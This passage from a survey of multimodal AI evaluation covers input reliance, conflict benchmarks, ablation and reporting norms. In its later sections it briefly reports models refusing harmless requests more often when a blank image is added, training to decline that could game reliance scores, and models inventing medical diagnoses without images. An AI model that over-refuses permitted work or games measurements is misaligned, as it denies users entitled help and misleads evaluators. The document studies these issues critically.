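The models' answers can still mislead if most of the 14 models share a weakness, such as difficulty reading charts. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second estimate, which applies partial information decomposition to the content of each question and its correct answer. They give this estimate more weight when it clearly favours one category. They acknowledge that the results still depend on which models are used. For example, models that understand molecular diagrams poorly can make a question look more synergistic than it is.

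### What people could answer

To test the labels, Zhang and colleagues collected human answers for 1,000 questions each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. They kept only questions that at least two of three people answered correctly when shown everything. Five people then answered each question with only the image and options, and five with only the question text and options. If most of a group answered correctly, the input they saw, image or text, counted as sufficient. A question is redundant if both inputs are sufficient, visual if only the image is, textual if only the text is, and synergistic if neither is.

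This is a sensible design, but luck affects the labels. Annotators had to choose an option, and some ScienceQA questions have only two. Five people guessing at random between two options produce a correct majority half the time, so a two-option question that needs both inputs would receive the synergistic label only a quarter of the time. With four options, it would receive that label about 80% of the time. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.56 for images and 0.63 for text.

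Some labels also mix evidence with reasonable guesses. One SEED-Bench question asks for the colour of a sidewalk, and it is labelled textual because most people chose "gray" without seeing the picture, even though the text contains no evidence about that sidewalk's colour.

The line between visual and synergistic questions depends on how much the options reveal about the missing question. A question about a man's shoes is visual because the options are types of footwear, which show what to look for. A question about the colour of the chair next to a blue couch is synergistic because the options are only colours, and the room contains many coloured things. Nobody can reliably answer either question without the picture, so it makes sense to combine the two categories when counting how many questions need the image.

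The table shows how often each method's label matched the human one.

| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Information decomposition alone | 46.4% | 26.5% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Differences in the models' raw accuracy | 35.3% | 50.3% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Standard item response model | 50.7% | 38.4% | 49.4% | 46.2% |
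| Multimodal item response model (M3IRT) | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

SRCoD leads M3IRT by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.9), so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On MMMU, though, simply subtracting accuracies beat M3IRT and came within 4.5 points of SRCoD.

SRCoD still disagrees with the human labels on nearly four questions in ten. Some of these disagreements must be errors in the human labels, but a benchmark maker who deleted every question that SRCoD labelled textual would probably discard many good ones. SRCoD's labels are more dependable for groups of questions than for individual ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted SRCoD without any Qwen models, and separately without any Ministral models, then tested the omitted models on ScienceQA and SEED-Bench. On questions labelled synergistic, those models scored 11 to 23 points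 higher with both inputs than with the better single input.

### Inputs that contradict each other

When either input could supply the answer, removing one often doesn't change the model's answer, and classifying the question by the inputs it requires only confirms that either is enough. A conflict test, in which the inputs disagree, can show which one the model follows. If a photograph of a green banana is captioned "a yellow banana" and the model is asked the banana's color, it will answer "green" if it follows the photograph and "yellow" if it follows the caption.

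Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, built 1,000 conflicts of this kind for models that accept text, images and sound. In each, a sentence such as "the bird is squawking", a picture and a recording depict three different things. The model must choose which of three options, each matching one input, describes what the example is mainly about. The Modality Selection Rate for a modality is the share of examples on which the model chooses the option matching that modality. A model with no preference would have a rate of 33% for each.

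Eight of the ten models followed the image in more than half of the examples. Gemini 3 Flash followed it in 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 72% and the text in 7%. The remaining two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each followed the text in 52%. All ten rarely followed the sound, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 did so in 1% of examples.

Yan and colleagues also tested the inputs in pairs. With only a sentence and a picture, all ten models followed the picture more often, including the two that favoured text when there was also a recording. Adding the recording, which those two models mostly disregard, reversed which of the other two inputs they followed more often. Describing a model as visual or textual after testing one combination of inputs is therefore risky. The wording of the question may also matter, since people too might say that an example is mainly about whatever its picture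 shows.

### When the inputs should agree

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, start with inputs that agree and then make them conflict. They chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar, that people could identify about equally well from video, sound or text (93 to 95% of the time). Each of the 255 questions asks for a fact about the subject, so the model has to recognise a guitar, for example, before it can say how many strings it has. Every question appears in eight versions, one for each combination of inputs left intact or replaced with those of another subject. Each version uses both real and computer-generated media, for a total of 4,080 examples. The options always include declining to answer.

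The table gives the average accuracy of ten models on the computer-generated media when they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Inputs left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video, sound and text | 90.0% |
| Video and text | 89.3% |
| Sound and text | 83.9% |
| Video and sound | 70.5% |
| Text only | 79.6% |
| Video only | 68.7% |
| Sound only | 36.4% |
| None | 52.6% |

Replacing the text hurt performance the most, while replacing the sound hardly hurt it. Al Nazi and colleagues use these conditions to calculate each input's Shapley value for each model. Text had the highest value in all ten models, and sound had a negative value in seven, which they interpret as sound being "actively detrimental" in most models. The averages in the table give values of 26.9 points for text, 14.7 for video and −4.2 for sound.

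The negative value for sound comes from how the benchmark scores answers. When no input is intact and all three show unrelated things, the correct response is nearly always to decline, so a model that tends to decline scores well. The same tendency lowers its score when only the sound is intact, because the correct response is then nearly always to answer the question. Adding intact sound to no other intact inputs therefore lowers average accuracy by 16.2 points, while in the other three comparisons in the calculation, intact sound raises accuracy by 0.7 to 4.3 points. If accuracy with no intact inputs were 20%, the rate for guessing among five options, the average value for sound would be +6.7.

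The results for individual models fit this explanation. The three models with positive values for sound scored lowest when nothing was intact, at 16.1, 19.6 and 43.5%. The evidence therefore suggests only that most of the models get little from sound, not that it harms them.

Text's lead doesn't have this problem, because changing the score for the condition with no intact inputs would shift all three Shapley values by the same amount, leaving text about 12 points ahead of video. The reason for the lead is less clear. The text inputs are short narrative passages, which Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge may be both richer than the other inputs and easier for systems built around language models. The models also don't always follow the text when it conflicts with the other inputs. They were still right 70.5% of the time when the text was replaced and the other two inputs were intact.

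MiniCPM-o 2.6 was tested on both benchmarks with opposite results, so either result alone would mislead a buyer about the model. The model followed the image in more than half of the three-way conflicts that Yan and colleagues constructed. In the experiments by Al Nazi and colleagues, its Shapley value was 26 points for text and 12 for video. The benchmarks differ in several ways that could explain this. For example, Yan and colleagues used a single sentence, a picture and a question about the main subject, while Al Nazi and colleagues used a passage, a video and a question with a factual answer.

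### From conflicts to ordinary inputs

Photographs and captions usually agree, so a conflict test is useful mainly if its results also apply when they agree, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Suppose a model adds up the evidence from its inputs, with 2.1 points from the picture and 2.0 from the caption. The model will follow the picture whenever the two disagree, giving the picture a selection rate of 100%, even though each input supplies about half the evidence when they agree. The selection rate shows which input has more influence on the model but doesn't measure the size of the difference.

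Models also react to the contradiction itself. In experiments by Al Nazi and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 declined to answer 7.5% of the questions when all inputs agreed, 18.2% when one input was replaced and 43.8% when two were. According to the human labels, declining was correct for only about 1% of the questions with two replaced inputs, although it is easy to defend, because nothing in two unrelated replacements marks the third input as the original. A model that declines more often when its inputs disagree isn't behaving as it would on ordinary inputs.

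Yan and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's preference between conflicting inputs is connected to hallucination, in which the model reports something that isn't there. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict which input the model would follow in a conflict, then applied them to standard hallucination tests. For POPE, a benchmark about objects in pictures, they treated the text as the potentially misleading input. In the model they examined most closely, the probe predicted a stronger preference for the misleading input when the model hallucinated. Across three models, the probe ranked a random hallucination above a random correct answer 87 to 99% of the time on POPE and 72 to 89% of the time on tests involving sound.

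This result is only a correlation, though the paper presents it as evidence that preference causes hallucination. For the detection tests, Yan and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer was "no", so every hallucination was a "yes". A probe that had picked up the model's tendency to say "yes" would have done just as well. They shuffled the answer letters, which rules out a preference for option A or B but not a tendency to say "yes". Repeating the test on questions whose correct answer is "yes" would help to show whether the probe detects more than that tendency.

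The results also concern single answers within a model, so they don't show that a model with a high image selection rate relies more on images in normal use than a model with a low one. One could test that by comparing selection rates with the accuracy the same models lose when an input is withheld. Gemini 3.1 Pro allows a rough comparison. It followed images far more often than sound in conflicts, and in the tests by Kang and colleagues it lost more accuracy without the visuals than without the sound. Both measures put images ahead of sound, but one model is too few to establish a relationship.

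### Looking for neglect inside the model

Asadi and colleagues showed that models can describe images they never received. They did not establish whether models ever answer without using the image even when they have it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

They first identified examples of neglect by comparing each model's responses with and without the image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model, given no image, said it couldn't answer, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out the remaining cases as ambiguous.

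Next, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. Both questions in such a pair share an image and ask the same thing, so a probe can't tell them apart by topic. They trained linear probes to recognise the mirage-like responses from the model's internal activity while the image was present. As a control, they trained a simple word-based classifier on the text of the responses. The table gives the accuracy of both. Guessing would be right about half the time.

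| Model | Benchmark | Probe on internal activity | Classifier on response text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probe did better in all six comparisons, but by 3 points or less in two of them, on test sets of at most 100 examples. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the probes detect more than surface wording. The VQA-RAD results support this fairly well, but the control is weak because a classifier that counts words misses their order and much of their meaning. A stronger text classifier might close some of the gap.

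Another type of probe, which used the difference between the model's internal activity with and without the image, reached 71 to 97% accuracy on the same pairs. That accuracy is much less surprising than it looks, because the labels also come from comparing the model with and without the image. The probe therefore had information from both of the conditions used to define the right answer. The published results for the models' attention components, which reach 81% with an ordinary linear probe, are probably too high as well, because the researchers chose the best component by its accuracy on the test data.

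A larger difficulty is that the labels may not show whether a model neglected the image. A model that uses the photograph of the yellow banana to answer "yellow" gives the same answer as it would without the photograph, so its response can count as mirage-like. The non-mirage label depends on whether the model reports that an image is missing, and developers' training choices partly determine whether it does. The probes may therefore detect something useful other than neglect, either that a question has an easy default answer or that a particular wording makes the model more confident.

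Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from patterns in the text and one in which it builds a false image internally and answers from that. Their evidence is mainly that probes work best on VQA-RAD, where the text helps least. They measure that help with the Prior Harnessing Index, which is the log-probability of the right answer given the question minus its log-probability given only "What is the answer?". For Ovis2.5-2B, the index averages 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, where the question text makes the right answer about 3.3 times as probable, and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where it makes the right answer about a third less probable. They also report that GPT-5-mini judged that people would need the image for 2,909 of the 2,969 VQA-RAD questions that produced mirage-like responses.

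These figures make it less likely that the text alone explains the VQA-RAD responses, but they don't show that the model forms a false image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two forms a hypothesis and their main finding correlational, and say that testing the hypothesis would require intervening in the model's internal activity. A simpler test could show whether the labels identify neglect at all. For each mirage-like response, a tester could replace the image with one that calls for a different answer. If the model's answer changes to match, the model was using the image.

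## What is reported now, and what researchers have asked for

Since 2020, several groups have proposed what authors should report alongside a multimodal model's accuracy. Their proposals differ because they address different problems, and only some would show how much the model relies on each input.

### Hessel and Lee's five results

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee warn against crediting a flexible model's lead over a simpler one to its ability to combine text with images. They point out that such leads are often small and can come from tuning, random starting points or the number of models tried. They ask authors to report the results of:

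1. a constant or random predictor
2. the strongest possible models that use only one input
3. the strongest possible additive model, which scores each input separately and adds the scores
4. the strongest possible model that can combine the inputs
5. the EMAP version of that model, which is its closest additive replacement.

The table gives these results for three of their own tasks. Each task uses a different measure (accuracy, AUC and F1, from left to right), so only figures in the same column are comparable.

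| Model | Sentiment of tweets | Overlap of Instagram image and caption | Relation of tweet text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 66.2 | 50.0 | 17.2 |
| Image only | 67.2 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| Text only | 73.1 | 81.2 | 37.6 |
| Additive | 76.1 | 80.9 | 51.3 |
| Best combining model | 80.9 | 81.5 | 53.4 |
| EMAP version of the best model | 80.7 | 81.3 | 51.0 |

On the Instagram task, the best model scores 81.5, well above the constant predictor's 50. A text-only model scores 81.2, almost as high without the pictures.

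The results for tweet sentiment are harder to interpret. The best model beats the text-only model by 7.8 points, and by EMAP's measure almost none of that gain comes from combining the inputs. Some of it may come from the best model's greater flexibility rather than from the pictures, because the text-only model is linear. A more flexible text-only model might close much of the gap, so Hessel and Lee's own baselines fall short of their request for the strongest possible single-input models. Comparing the two linear models is fairer, and in that comparison adding the pictures improves the score by 3 points.

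Hessel and Lee think reviewers shouldn't automatically reject a new task when models gain nothing from combining its inputs. Human experiments, careful design or a real-world use could also justify the task.

### A score for each input

A year later, Gat and colleagues asked researchers to report the perceptual score alongside accuracy. They doubted that anyone could create unbiased datasets, so they wanted a check that would work on any dataset. They also thought researchers knew little about which inputs their models used because there was no easy way to measure this.

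Their score would help with the tweet example, because it would measure how much the best model relies on the pictures and wouldn't require training another model. But it doesn't show how well a model could do with one input alone, so Gat and colleagues also had to train an answer-only classifier on SocialIQ.

Hessel and Lee's list includes single-input models, which show how useful each input is on its own, and EMAP, which shows whether the best model gains from combining inputs. Nothing on the list measures how much that model relies on each input.

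### A checklist for fair comparisons

Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, tested whether the reported gains from multimodal methods hold in a fair comparison. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on nine datasets with 2 to 23 modalities. They also built SimBaMM, a deliberately simple model that encodes each input separately and passes the results to a standard transformer.

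No method had more than about a 30% probability of beating the simple model by over 1%. The simple model had a 53% probability of beating the best single-input model by over 1%, and a 41% probability of losing to it by that much. Rheude and colleagues acknowledge that they started from settings that worked well for the simple model, which may have favoured it.

Rheude and colleagues also re-examined AUG, a method presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, on recordings of actors expressing emotions. The original evaluation had no validation data, so the model was chosen using the test set, and the same actors appeared in both training and testing. Once they corrected the data splits and tuned the methods consistently, the simple model matched or beat AUG.

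Their resulting checklist has six items:

- Use the same training conditions and data splits for every method.
- Test a new component on the same base architecture as its rivals.
- Include simple and single-input baselines.
- Tune the baselines as well as the new method.
- Use cross-validation that keeps each person's data in one split, and report the mean and standard deviation.
- Test on several diverse datasets.

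The checklist doesn't include ablation or a reliance score. Its baselines would often expose unimodal collapse, because a model that uses only one input should do no better than a good model trained on that input alone. But if a model with 23 inputs beats the best single-input model, the baselines don't show whether it used all 23 or only two.

Rheude and colleagues left out vision-language models, which they regard as a special case, so their results don't show how much models like Gemini gain from images.

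### Routine ablation

*Mirage* (Asadi and colleagues, March 2026) ends with three priorities. The first is to make testing with each modality removed a standard part of any multimodal evaluation. The second is to use private or regularly updated benchmarks. The third is to use measures of reliance that go beyond accuracy, such as the difference between a model's accuracy with and without images.

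This comes closest to a general rule for reporting reliance, but it leaves the choice of score open. *Mirage* itself mostly uses a ratio, which can rank models differently than the drop in accuracy does. On the laboratory questions that Han and colleagues tested, Gemini 4 Argon lost 23.5 points without images and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 19.7, so Argon relied on images more as measured by the drop. But Argon also kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy, 57% against 55%, which suggests it relied on them less.

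Asadi and colleagues also want routine ablation because it shows what a model does when an image is missing. They asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a hospital's upload failed silently, a model like this could report an emergency instead of a missing file. Even a model that relies heavily on images when it has them could fail in this way, so a reliance score wouldn't replace checking what the model writes without them.

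They also propose that a system in use compare its answer, before replying, with the one it gives without the image, and treat a close match as a warning. They report that a companion study used such a check, along with other comparisons, on models for heart imaging, and that this reduced the rate of invented images to zero while preserving diagnostic accuracy. A check based only on matching answers would raise false alarms when a patient's notes already state what the scan shows, as with the captioned banana.

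### Testing a benchmark once or testing every model

Single-input baselines are already common in research on new multimodal methods. Rheude and colleagues found them in 82% of the papers they surveyed, while 21% gave error bars and 11% used cross-validation. None reported hyperparameter tuning or tests of statistical significance. (The 82% must be based on a total other than 19 papers, since 15 of 19 is 79% and 16 of 19 is 84%.) Rheude and colleagues add that researchers don't tune these baselines as they tune their own methods, which makes the baselines easier to beat.

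Researchers working on vision-language benchmarks use ablation of finished models in two ways. Some run models without images once, while building the benchmark, to find and remove questions that don't need the images. MMMU-Pro and MicroVQA both screened their questions this way. Others report how every model they test performs with an input removed. Han and colleagues did so for 28 models and Kang and colleagues for 14, and VT-Bench includes a reliance score for each model in its results.

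Screening a benchmark once says little about later models, as GPT-5.1's high image-free scores on both of these benchmarks showed.

Publishing image-free accuracy for every model in the original paper only partly solves the problem. Measuring it for a new model requires a second run of the benchmark without the images. Unless the benchmark's rules require that run, the table of reliance scores soon covers only old models.

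One-time screening appears to be the more common practice for vision-language benchmarks, but the evidence is a handful of examples, not a count.

### Announcements from model developers

Developers present visual ability as a selling point. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) lists vision among the areas in which the models improved. In its July report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it tested the model on multimodal tasks as well as coding, mathematics and other work. *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) presents a Google test of how AI agents reason through visually complex tasks, with results for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the state of the art in computer use and browsing.

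Accuracy alone can't show whether better results on multimodal tests come from better vision. A web-browsing agent, for example, may get from the page's underlying text what a screenshot would have shown.

The statements don't show whether the companies also ran their tests without images, so they can't establish how common such reporting is among developers. But outside researchers like Han and colleagues have produced image-free scores for some commercial models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, without access to the models' internals. A developer that already runs a visual benchmark could produce these scores with little more than a second run without the images.

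### A count from clinical research

*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, October 2026) examined what 177 medical studies reported about models that combine data sources such as scans, laboratory results and medical records. Such reports bear on whether an extra scan or test is worth ordering, so an inflated gain from adding one could lead a hospital to pay for data that add little.

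Of the 177 studies, 81 came from an earlier review whose search ended in January 2025. For later work, Feng found 926 records in the medical database PubMed and had GPT-5.6 screen their titles and abstracts. Feng drew a random sample of 170, including some it had rejected, and 96 were eligible. Sampling the rejected records allows correction for screening errors, but gives a few studies a lot of weight. Five studies from the group that GPT-5.6 rejected most firmly represent about 84 of the estimated 434 eligible ones. Leaving that group out changed the estimates by at most 6.3 percentage points, so the main findings don't depend on it.

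Feng took one comparison from each study, between its main multimodal model and the strongest competing model that used less of the data, on the same test set and by the same measure. To avoid favoring multimodal models, Feng never chose the main model by its score. The multimodal model did better in 85% of the earlier studies and an estimated 89% of the later ones.

In the 127 studies that gave an AUROC for both models, the median gain was small, at 0.042. (The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't.) The largest gain, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image-only model had an AUROC of 0.26, far worse than guessing.

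### Missing rivals and inflated gains

The best single-input model in a paper may not be the best one that could have been built. If a multimodal model combines a scan with laboratory results and medical history, a complete comparison needs a separate model for each of the three. Studies that tested every input separately reported an average gain of 0.046 from combining inputs, compared with 0.080 in the other studies. After adjustment for test-set size, external validation and period, the difference was 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.056).

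Studies with and without complete comparisons may differ in other ways, so Feng also looked within 78 studies that had a full set of comparisons. For example, if a scan-only model has an AUROC of 0.80, a laboratory-only model 0.74 and the combined model 0.84, the gain over the strongest baseline is 0.04. Without the scan-only model, the reported gain would be 0.10. Leaving out the strongest baseline would have raised the average gain across the 78 studies from 0.046 to 0.108. Removing that baseline can't lower the gain, but the size of the increase shows how much a missing baseline can matter.

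A milder assumption, probably closer to what happens in practice, is that each study built only one single-source model, chosen at random. The average gain would then have been about 0.081, almost exactly what the incomplete studies reported. The missing single-source model is often one based on structured clinical data, such as age and test results. In 27 of 60 studies that included such a model, it was the best single-source model or tied for best.

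The table shows how many studies reported each kind of evidence. The figures for later studies are estimates for all eligible records in the PubMed search.

| Evidence in the paper | Earlier studies | Later studies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for every data source | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Uncertainty of the gain | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Gain tested at another site or in another population or setting | 28.4% | 20.9% |
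| Whether predicted risks match observed rates | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Whether using the model could improve decisions | 9.9% | 24.1% |
| The trained model's performance with a whole modality missing | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Cost or burden of obtaining the extra data | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Predictions made prospectively | 0% | 0% |

Only about 12% of the studies reported a gain, gave its uncertainty and confirmed it on outside data. Yet 84% of the earlier studies and an estimated 88% of the later ones claimed their model could be clinically useful or would improve care.

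The fall in complete comparisons, from 69% to 46%, is probably too large to be due to chance. One person coded all the studies, but a second reviewer independently checked 36 of them and agreed on this item in 94% of cases. These figures are compatible with the 82% that Rheude and colleagues found, because they counted papers with any single-input baseline, while Feng required one for every source. Feng also excluded studies with no comparison, so the share of all multimodal clinical papers with complete comparisons must be even lower.

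The row for missing modalities is the closest available count of ablations. Few authors tested their finished model without one of its inputs, and those who did may have wanted to know how well it works when a patient hasn't had a scan. The same test would also provide the figures for a reliance score.

### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medical journals already use reporting checklists, including TRIPOD+AI for clinical prediction models and CLAIM for AI in medical imaging. According to Feng, guidance for prediction-model studies covers how each model was developed and how it performs, but multimodal studies also need a specified set of comparators. Feng wants a separately fitted model for every data source, tested on the same patients. Authors who already hold the data could add these models with little extra work. Feng also suggests that journals ask authors who claim clinical usefulness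 to state what level of evidence they reached.

This request is close to the single-input baselines that Hessel and Lee, and Rheude and colleagues, want. Feng deliberately didn't count masking an input of the finished model as a substitute. That makes sense for deciding whether to order a scan, because the decision depends on what the scan adds to the information doctors already have. A hospital that has bought a model and wants to know whether it uses the scans also needs the masking test.

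## What a reporting norm would have to specify

Authors asked only to "report reliance" must make about a dozen choices, several of which can change a result by more than the gap between two models. A workable norm would set a default for each choice and ask authors to state any departure from it. The safest defaults are raw figures that readers can recompute, even where a single score would be easier to compare.

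### A test of 1,000 questions

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions about images, each with four answer options, and then asks them all again without the images.

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 480 | 280 |
| Wrong with the image | 40 | 200 |

Accuracy is 76% with the images and 52% without them, a difference of 24 percentage points. Whether the model answers correctly depends on the image for 320 questions, or 32%. The difference in accuracy is smaller because the 40 questions answered correctly only without the image offset 40 of the 280 answered correctly only with it.

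As with GPT-5.1's results on MMMU-Pro, the two accuracies don't determine these counts. Correctness could change on anywhere from 24% to 72% of questions.

The uncertainty of the difference depends on these counts too. For paired answers,

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

where *b* is the number right only with the image, *c* the number right only without it, and *n* the number of questions. Here the standard error is 1.62 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.2 points either way. At the two extremes it would be 2.6 and 5.0 points, so readers can't work out the interval from the accuracies alone.

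*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports all four outcomes for 20 models on 2,579 image questions from Japanese licensing examinations for health professions. GPT-5 answered 26.6% of the questions correctly only with the image and 3.7% only without it, so the image raised its accuracy by 22.9 points. For Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, the image raised accuracy by 0.3 points but changed whether the model answered correctly on 16.3% of the questions.

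Guessing also makes answers change between runs, so the changes don't show that images helped Hulu-Med 4B on half of those questions and misled it on the other half. The medical models as a group scored at chance on questions whose answer options were images, and Xun and colleagues suspect that most of the changes have little to do with the images.

Similar caution applies to the 40 questions in the invented test. With images, the model got 240 questions wrong. Guessing at random among four options would produce about 60 correct answers to those 240, so the 40 are not evidence that images misled the model.

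### Listing the inputs

"Text" can mean the question, the answer options, a caption or a doctor's report, and a reliance figure for images depends on which of these the model has. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked the medical model MedGemma-27B yes-or-no questions about 3,199 chest X-rays. They replaced each X-ray with another, usually from the same patient, and counted how often the answer changed. It changed on 20.94% of trials when the question was the only text, and on 4.26% when the model also had the radiologist's report. A table that listed either figure as "image reliance" without saying whether the model had the report would mislead a hospital.

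Answer options carry information as well. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two models, accuracy fell by 25 points with all inputs intact and by more than 60 points with two of the three inputs replaced. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Qwen3.5-397B answered 65.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when given the image, question and options, 56.0% without the question and 29.1% without the image. The image and options alone were often enough to identify the answer.

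A sensible default is to keep the question and options in every run, treat a caption or report as a separate input, and count text inside an image as part of the image. Authors should mark questions whose answers are printed in the image, since a model can answer those by reading the text.

A reporting norm would have to treat questions with pictures as answer options separately, because removing the images also removes the options. Xun and colleagues used 2,579 questions, and 223 of them are of this kind.

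### Replacement, prompt and settings

For closed models, the simplest default is to leave out the image and change nothing else in the prompt. This measures how well the model scores from the text alone. The prompt shouldn't mention the missing image, because GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing. Models that can't run without an image need a blank one, and the report should say when one was used.

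A model can respond differently to a blank image than to no image, even when the image is irrelevant to the request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmless written requests with and without a blank image. Adding the image raised the refusal rate from 40.0% to 74.1% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 4.5% to 15.6% for Gemma-3-12B. For Gemma, padding the request with extra text raised the rate more, to 29.6%, so some of the effect may come from any change to the prompt.

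Authors should publish the exact prompt, including the order of the inputs. In an earlier version of the X-ray test, which didn't tell the model to answer yes or no, swapping the X-rays changed 17.07% of answers when the image came before the question and 12.75% when it came after. Neither run included the radiologist's report.

All other settings should match across runs. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning effort to "high" with images and "medium" without them, because some image-free answers never finished at the high setting. They report that the lower setting made no significant difference to accuracy on selected datasets. Any effect probably lowered image-free accuracy, which would work against their claim that models do well without images but also inflate the measured gain from images. When one condition can't run at the chosen setting, the tester should run both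 at the lower setting.

It also helps to record which model the provider says produced each answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, a query that Claude Fable 5 declines passes to Claude Opus 4.8. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the provider's system listed Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refused items. If a fallback operated in only one condition, the comparison would be between two models.

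### Refusals, failures and gaming

Suppose that in the invented test the model declines to answer 80 questions without the image but gets 60 of them right with the image. Counting refusals as wrong gives the gain of 24 points. Counting each refusal as a quarter of a correct answer, the expected score from a guess, lowers the gain to 22 points. Dropping those 80 questions from both runs lowers it to 19.6 points.

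Papers could count refusals as wrong by default and report their number for each condition, so that readers can apply another rule. They would also need to break refusals down by question type. In the image-free test of *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Gemma-4-31B refused every question about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 about counting. Three other models never refused a question in that test.

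Answers can be missing because the provider's system blocked them, not only because the model refused. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.36%, while three other models scored between 20.9% and 27.7%. The provider's system had blocked nearly all of Claude Fable 5's answers, so the score contained almost no information about its medical ability. Javadov and colleagues count answers cut off by the length limit, technical errors, refusals and unreadable answers separately. On film posters and plot summaries, 99.8% of GPT-5.6's answers were usable, compared with 93.2% for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B. Readers could mistake a gap of that size for a small difference in how much the models rely on each input.

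The treatment of refusals also gives developers an easy way to improve a published score. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions paired with the proper image, a blank one or a wrong one, and taught them to decline in the last two cases. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of test questions with a blank or wrong image. Training reduced this to 3–18% and eliminated unsupported answers for blank images.

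This is useful behaviour, but it would distort a reliance score. If the invented model learned to decline whenever an image was missing, its image-free accuracy would fall to zero and its gain from images would jump from 24 to 76 points. It might use images exactly as before. On an outside benchmark, the trained model's accuracy with images stayed within one point of the original's. (The training has a cost. Across four training runs of one model, it wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions with a proper image.)

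Publishing refusals would expose this kind of improvement. Replacing the image with one that calls for a different answer makes the test harder to game. *VisualFLIP* (2026) pairs questions this way, and even models with high overall accuracy often failed to change their answer when the decisive detail changed. But a developer could train on such pairs, and a model that relies on a telltale background would pass some of them without the intended reasoning. A norm therefore shouldn't treat a higher reliance score as a better result.

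### The outcome

Whether removing an input raises or lowers accuracy can depend on the outcome measured. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tests whether a model can read the record of an AI agent's failed task and identify the stage and cause of the failure. When the text of the record was enough to explain the failure, removing the screenshots and other images raised accuracy on the stage from 52.8% to 63.2% but lowered accuracy on the cause from 29.6% to 24.8%.

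Counting only final answers can also miss most of an effect. In *Mr.LHDR*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-235B on 102 research questions that each take about a dozen steps. Withholding the images cut its final-answer accuracy from 7.8% to 3.9%, a difference of four questions. Its score for correct intermediate conclusions fell from 34.2% to 21.6%, with a 95% interval of 6.9 to 18.9 points for the drop.

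Probabilities are even more sensitive. In the earlier version of the X-ray test, when the radiologist's report was included, swapping the image changed 4.7% of the answers. But it shifted the log-odds of "yes" against "no" by more than 0.5 on 32.2% of trials, enough to move a 50% probability to about 62%.

For benchmarks with right answers, the four counts are the best default. Authors should also report the share of questions on which the answer changed, because the counts don't show when one wrong answer replaces another. If the invented model switched between wrong answers on 90 of the 200 questions it never got right, its answers changed on 41% of all questions.

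A change rate is more informative when readers also know how often the answer should have changed. *TRIAD* (2026) compares actual changes with correct ones for groups of related questions with altered pictures or sounds. For every model tested, the mismatch was larger when the sound changed than when the picture did.

### Credit, when methods disagree

Two respectable methods can give different shares for the same model, so a reader may reasonably question the value of publishing either. Some of these disagreements come only from the rule for dividing credit, and they matter less once the underlying accuracies are public.

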